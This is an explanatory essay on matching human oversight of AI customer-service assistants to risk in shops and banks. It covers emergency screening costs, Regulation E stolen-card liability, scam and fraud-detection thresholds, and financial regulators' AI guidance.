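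Some routine requests involve hazards. For example, a customer may want to return a phone charger because it got so hot that it melted. The assistant can apply the refund policy correctly and still make a serious mistake if nobody tells the product safety team, because other customers may have the same charger plugged in beside their beds. At a supermarket that sells paracetamol, a customer may ask the assistant whether she can take two more tablets, and the question carries the same hidden risk as it does in a pharmacy.

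In 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered a meal planner that used AI to turn customers' leftovers into recipes. When a user entered water, bleach and ammonia, it suggested a refreshing drink called "aromatic water mix", which would give off toxic gas. The user was testing the planner, and the company complained that a small minority of people were using it inappropriately. An accident was therefore less likely than the headlines implied, but Pak'nSave could easily have prevented the suggestion by accepting only ingredients from a list of foods. It did warn users that no human reviewed the recipes, but that warning would do little to protect a child who trusted one.

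New assistants will combine low-stakes and high-stakes tasks even more closely. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, a press release from November 2026, announces a personal assistant that shops, handles returns and books "anything from a table for two, to a babysitter". The company is testing it with a small group, and users approve the email replies it drafts. Booking the wrong table could spoil an evening, while booking an unsuitable babysitter could lead to a child being harmed. As in a clinic, the oversight tier should therefore depend on the request, not the kind of business.

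### The case against screening every chat

Checking the content of every conversation for emergencies takes up staff time with false alarms, and this problem is worst where emergencies are rarest. Suppose a shoe shop's assistant also holds 100,000 conversations a day, but only one customer every ten days describes a medical emergency. A detector as accurate as the standard pharmacy assistant would raise about 10,500 false alarms for each emergency it found, a thousand times as many as in the pharmacy. If an adviser spent five minutes on each false alarm, reviewing them would take about 110 eight-hour shifts per emergency found, which would make alert fatigue very likely.

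At $30 an hour, the reviews would cost about $26,000 per emergency found, far less than the assumed $500,000 cost of missing one. If the assistant instead sent every flagged customer to hospital, and each unnecessary trip cost $500, the false alarms would cost more than $5 million per emergency.

Privacy is a stronger objection. For each emergency, a stranger would read the conversations of about 10,500 people shopping for shoes, and the detector would tend to select those who had mentioned an illness or a pregnancy. The shop would then hold sensitive information that it has no other use for and might leak.

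A shop can avoid much of this by letting the assistant respond first to flagged messages, without human involvement. The assistant can add a line about when to seek urgent help, and the shop need not store the flag or show the conversation to anyone. If each unnecessary line causes annoyance worth 10 cents, the false alarms cost about $1,050 per emergency found. Human reviewers can then concentrate on products that can injure people, such as food, medicines, cleaning chemicals and electrical goods. If 2,000 of a supermarket's 100,000 daily conversations concern these products, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 20 false alerts a day, which one adviser can read in under two hours.

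A customer who asks a shoe shop for wider boots because one leg has suddenly swollen would get only an automatic message. He may have a blood clot, so the message should tell him to get medical help that day, and a shop adviser could hardly give him better advice.

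## Oversight in finance

Suppose three customers write to a bank's assistant in the same minute. One asks for her balance, another does not recognise a $60 charge from a website, and the third can't find her debit card and asks how to order a new one. Most of what they could lose is money, which someone can repay, and nobody's life is at risk. The conversations differ mainly in how quickly a wrong answer could cost money.

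| Conversation | What a miss costs | What the assistant should do | When staff should step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance query | Usually little, though a wrong figure can lead to an overdraft fee | Read the balance from the account system | Afterwards, by sampling |
| Disputed charge | The amount in dispute, and possibly a missed legal deadline | Record the claim and its date | Within a working day |
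| Stolen card or scam in progress | More with every hour, sometimes every minute | Offer to freeze the card or hold the payment | During the conversation |

Customers don't always say whether they have a routine question or are reporting possible fraud. "Why is my balance $400 lower than yesterday?" looks like a balance query, but it may be the first sign of a theft. An assistant that replies only with the correct balance could miss the theft.

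### How the loss from a stolen card grows

In the United States, the federal rule Regulation E divides the loss from unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card payments and cash withdrawals, between the customer and the bank. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, the customer's share after losing a card depends solely on how promptly she reports it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that even carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, can't increase her share.

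A customer who reports the loss within two business days of discovering it pays at most $50. If she takes longer, she may pay up to $500. A further deadline falls 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer. Wipfli's *Regulation E consumer liability* notes that she is liable for any transfers after that date if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented them. Her liability for those transfers has no upper limit.

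Suppose a thief takes a customer's card on a Monday and withdraws $100 every day, starting that day. She notices at once that the card is missing, and the bank sends her statement on day 30. If the bank can show that a prompt report would have stopped the later withdrawals, they divide the loss like this:

| Customer reports at the end of | Total stolen | Customer pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
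| Day 3 (Wednesday) | $300 | $50 | $250 |
| Day 8 (the next Monday) | $800 | $500 | $300 |
| Day 90 | $9,000 | $500 | $8,500 |
| Day 100 | $10,000 | $1,500 | $8,500 |

Now suppose she does tell the bank's assistant on the first evening that someone has taken her card, and asks for a new one. The assistant orders the replacement but doesn't block the old card. She assumes the old card is blocked, and finds out on day 8 that $800 is gone. Blocking it that first evening would have prevented seven of the eight withdrawals, so the cost of the error is $700.

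A $700 error justifies escalating even when theft is unlikely. If it costs $5 of an adviser's time to check a conversation, escalating is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 5/705, or about 0.7%. The assistant can do even better by offering to freeze the card itself. If an unnecessary offer causes 10 cents' worth of annoyance, offering is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above about 1 in 7,000. The assistant can also make the offer at 3 a.m., when the bank may have few advisers on duty.

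### Whether telling the assistant counts as telling the bank

If the customer's message counts as notice, she reported the theft on the first day and pays $50, and the bank pays $750. If it does not, she pays $500 and the bank pays $300. The answer changes how much each of them pays by $450 but does not change the $700 error cost.

Her message probably counts as notice. Under Regulation E, a customer gives notice when she takes the steps reasonably necessary to provide the bank with the relevant information, whether or not a particular employee receives it. She can do this in person, by telephone or in writing. A call to a voice bot is made by telephone, and a typed chat is arguably in writing. Even if the bank told customers to report thefts elsewhere, notice to a different address or phone number counts under the official interpretation if the customer gave it in a reasonable manner.

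The regulation does not mention chatbots, however, and the wording of the message matters. A customer who writes "Someone has taken my card" has given the bank the information it needs, but "How do I order a new card?" is probably not enough, since people also replace worn-out cards. In the second case, the assistant should ask what happened to the old card.

Notice of a disputed charge also starts an investigation. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* lists the errors a bank must investigate, including unauthorised transfers, wrong amounts and the bank's own arithmetic mistakes. The bank normally has 10 business days to reach a decision. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer's account, and up to 90 for some transfers, including debit card purchases. If the assistant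 treats a dispute as a general enquiry, the bank can miss these deadlines without knowing about the dispute.

A nightly search of the day's chats for unrecognised reports would work well for meeting those deadlines, because the bank would lose only one day out of ten. It would work less well for the customer with the stolen card, who would lose another $100 before anyone acted, under the assumptions above. Many thieves would take the whole balance on the first day.

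### Scams that the customer takes part in

In another common fraud, a caller claiming to be from the bank persuades a customer to move her savings to a "safe account". While he waits on the line, she asks the bank's assistant how to raise her transfer limit. The assistant explains, and she transfers $8,000 within minutes.

In the United States, Regulation E generally does not protect a customer who is tricked into making a transfer herself, so most of the loss falls on her rather than on the bank. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to refund most victims of such scams for domestic transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. A British bank therefore has a stronger financial reason to detect the scam than an American one, though the total loss from a missed scam is the same in both countries.

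Asking the customer to confirm a payment works well when a thief has her card, but much less well when a scammer on the phone has persuaded her to send the money herself. She will confirm it because she believes the caller, who may also have told her what to answer. Delaying the transfer gives her time to hang up and think. Suppose a delay of a few hours costs a customer making a genuine transfer $5 and saves half of the victims from losing $8,000. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of a scam is above about 0.12%, so near that threshold the bank would delay about 800 genuine transfers for each scam. Customers may accept this for unusual transfers to new recipients, but they would not tolerate it for every payment.

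### What fraud detection has already solved

Banks were using software to weigh these two errors long before they had chatbots. Their fraud detectors estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent, then approve it, block it or ask the customer to confirm it. Elkan's credit card figures, which make a missed fraud more expensive as the payment grows, give a separate blocking threshold for each amount:

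| Payment | Cost of a missed fraud | Cost of a false alarm | Block if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $70 | $21 | 23% |
| $500 | $520 | $30 | 5.5% |
| $5,000 | $5,020 | $120 | 2.3% |

For even larger payments, the threshold levels off at about 2%, because the bank also loses its 2% fee when it blocks a legitimate payment. A single threshold for all amounts would either let too many large frauds through or block too many small purchases.

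The amount is only a rough guide to the cost, though. Thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny payment, and missing that payment exposes the account to larger ones. Elkan's flat $20 cost for annoying a customer by refusing a legitimate payment is also too low if she is buying petrol at midnight and has no other card.

Even mature detectors make many errors of both kinds. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024 but missed £722 million, about a third of the total by value. Customers lost another £451 million in transfers that fraudsters tricked them into making. The miss rate by number of payments may well be higher, since a detector that follows the threshold rule lets more small frauds through.

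Banks publish much less about false alarms. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud was fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year. The paper's method, which compares each payment with the cardholder's past behaviour, reduced false alarms by 54% in a test on 1.85 million payments at a large bank. These figures are old, and current detectors may do better.

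Four false alarms for each fraud is far fewer than the pharmacy assistant's ten for each emergency. Customers usually notice missing money and report it, so the bank can use the frauds its detector missed to improve it. These reports help less with improving a bank's assistant, because a customer who reports missing money may not mention that she told the assistant a week earlier. Staff who handle theft claims should therefore check for earlier chats.

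### What bank chatbots have done so far

The bureau that oversees Regulation E estimated in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Drawing on customer complaints, it described people who could not reach a human, and chatbots that failed to recognise a dispute or repeated the account information that the customer was disputing.

The study gave no error rates and mostly concerned simple programs that respond to keywords, so it is weak evidence about current assistants. A language model is much more likely than those programs to recognize "I never bought this" as a dispute. The study was also a warning, not a binding rule, and in 2025 the bureau's leadership told staff to halve the number of company examinations. But Regulation E is still in force, so a bank that overlooks a dispute has the same legal problem as before.

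Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a more recent example of what can go wrong when a bank relies on automation. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bot triages incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, and the bank said it had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took a complaint to Australia's Fair Work Commission, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. In August the bank reversed the decision and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*).

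The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that calls had in fact increased and that managers needed staff to work overtime. The bank's own figure does not obviously support the cuts either. If each call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, which is a 38-hour week's work for about nine people. Cutting 45 jobs would make sense only if each call took about 50 minutes, or if the bot also saved a lot of time on the remaining calls.

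None of these reports includes how often the bot sent callers to the wrong place or how long urgent callers waited. Those figures would matter more to a customer with a stolen card than the total number of calls. A bot that handles balance queries leaves staff with fewer but harder calls, so a bank should base staffing on how quickly staff can answer a theft report at the busiest time of day.

### How supervisors tie review to risk

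For 15 years, the main American guidance on checking banks' models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance ties the amount of review to a model's "materiality", which combines the model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on its output. A bank may need only to list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models warrant stricter testing, and materiality helps determine how often the bank monitors them, though the guidance does not suggest any intervals.

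It also calls for "effective challenge" by reviewers with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the influence to get faults fixed.

The guidance has a large gap on AI assistants because it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which can act without step-by-step instructions. It covers a conventional fraud detector but not a language-model chatbot that takes theft reports at the same bank. It is also unenforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI.

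The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. Its main principle, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure increase. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data to systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers' money.

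Examiners may also consider whether a bank can reverse an action. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to get closer attention. Freezing a card by mistake causes a short inconvenience, but a thief who persuades an assistant to unfreeze it can take money that the bank may never recover. The assistant should therefore be able to freeze a card alone, while unfreezing should require a strong identity check or human approval.

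A bank could still underestimate the risk of its assistant by looking only at its permissions. The assistant in the earlier example couldn't freeze cards or move money, but it caused a $700 loss by failing to act. The risk assessment has to include such omissions.

The OCC's supervisory framework for AI in banking creates no new requirements and does not say how often to check a system. It does recognise that testing a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its supplier updates it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

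FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, gives them similar advice. Its 2026 report on oversight, published in December 2025, has a separate section on generative AI and discusses AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Young's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) quotes the report's recommendations for thorough testing and continued monitoring of prompts and answers. Monitoring prompts matters because a customer's report of theft appears in the prompt, and a reviewer who read only the assistant's polite instructions for ordering a new card would see nothing wrong.

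The risks that FINRA executive Greg Ruppert lists in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* include agents that act beyond their authority or leave no clear record of their reasoning. He also reports that firms are beginning to explore agents that carry out routine fraud checks and escalate cases faster.

Singapore has gone further than the United States by covering all financial institutions and every form of AI in one set of guidelines. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed that firms rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. Reliance is a useful addition because the same error does more damage if nobody checks the output before acting on it. The authority issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms have until October 2027 to meet the expectations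 on governance and risk assessment, and until October 2028 to meet the rest.

Under the final guidelines, basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails and summarising internal meetings, while decisions about credit and insurance need stricter controls, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. A customer service chatbot could need either level of control, depending on whether the customer wants to know the branch's opening hours or stop a payment. A bank should either rate the whole chatbot by its riskiest conversations or separate those conversations and treat them differently.

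American examiners have also begun asking banks whether they can shut an AI system down, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October 2026 they were asking how banks approve and track the actions of AI agents. Shutting down a faulty assistant stops it from misleading more customers, but customers will still lose their cards and need them frozen. The bank therefore needs enough staff, or a simple automated line for freezing cards, to take over the assistant's work.

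### Deadlines for reporting a fault

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It sets deadlines for telling the regulator about a major failure of their computer systems:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First notification | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
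| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the first notification |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report |

The first deadline is much shorter than the 10 or 15 days that European device makers generally have to report a death or serious injury. The speed and spread of the harm explain the difference better than its severity. A death is worse than a payment outage, but a failure at one bank can stop payments for millions of people within hours and affect other banks.

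Most errors by a bank's assistant would never trigger these deadlines. The criteria for a major incident include the number of customers affected, the length of the outage and the financial loss, with thresholds such as 100,000 customers or €100,000. If an update made the assistant miss 20 theft reports a day, at a cost of $700 each, the bank would lose $14,000 a day. The loss could take more than a week to pass the financial threshold, and that alone might not make the incident major. The bank therefore needs its own, lower threshold for acting on such a fault. For example, it could switch the assistant back to its previous version after finding two missed theft reports in one day's review sample.
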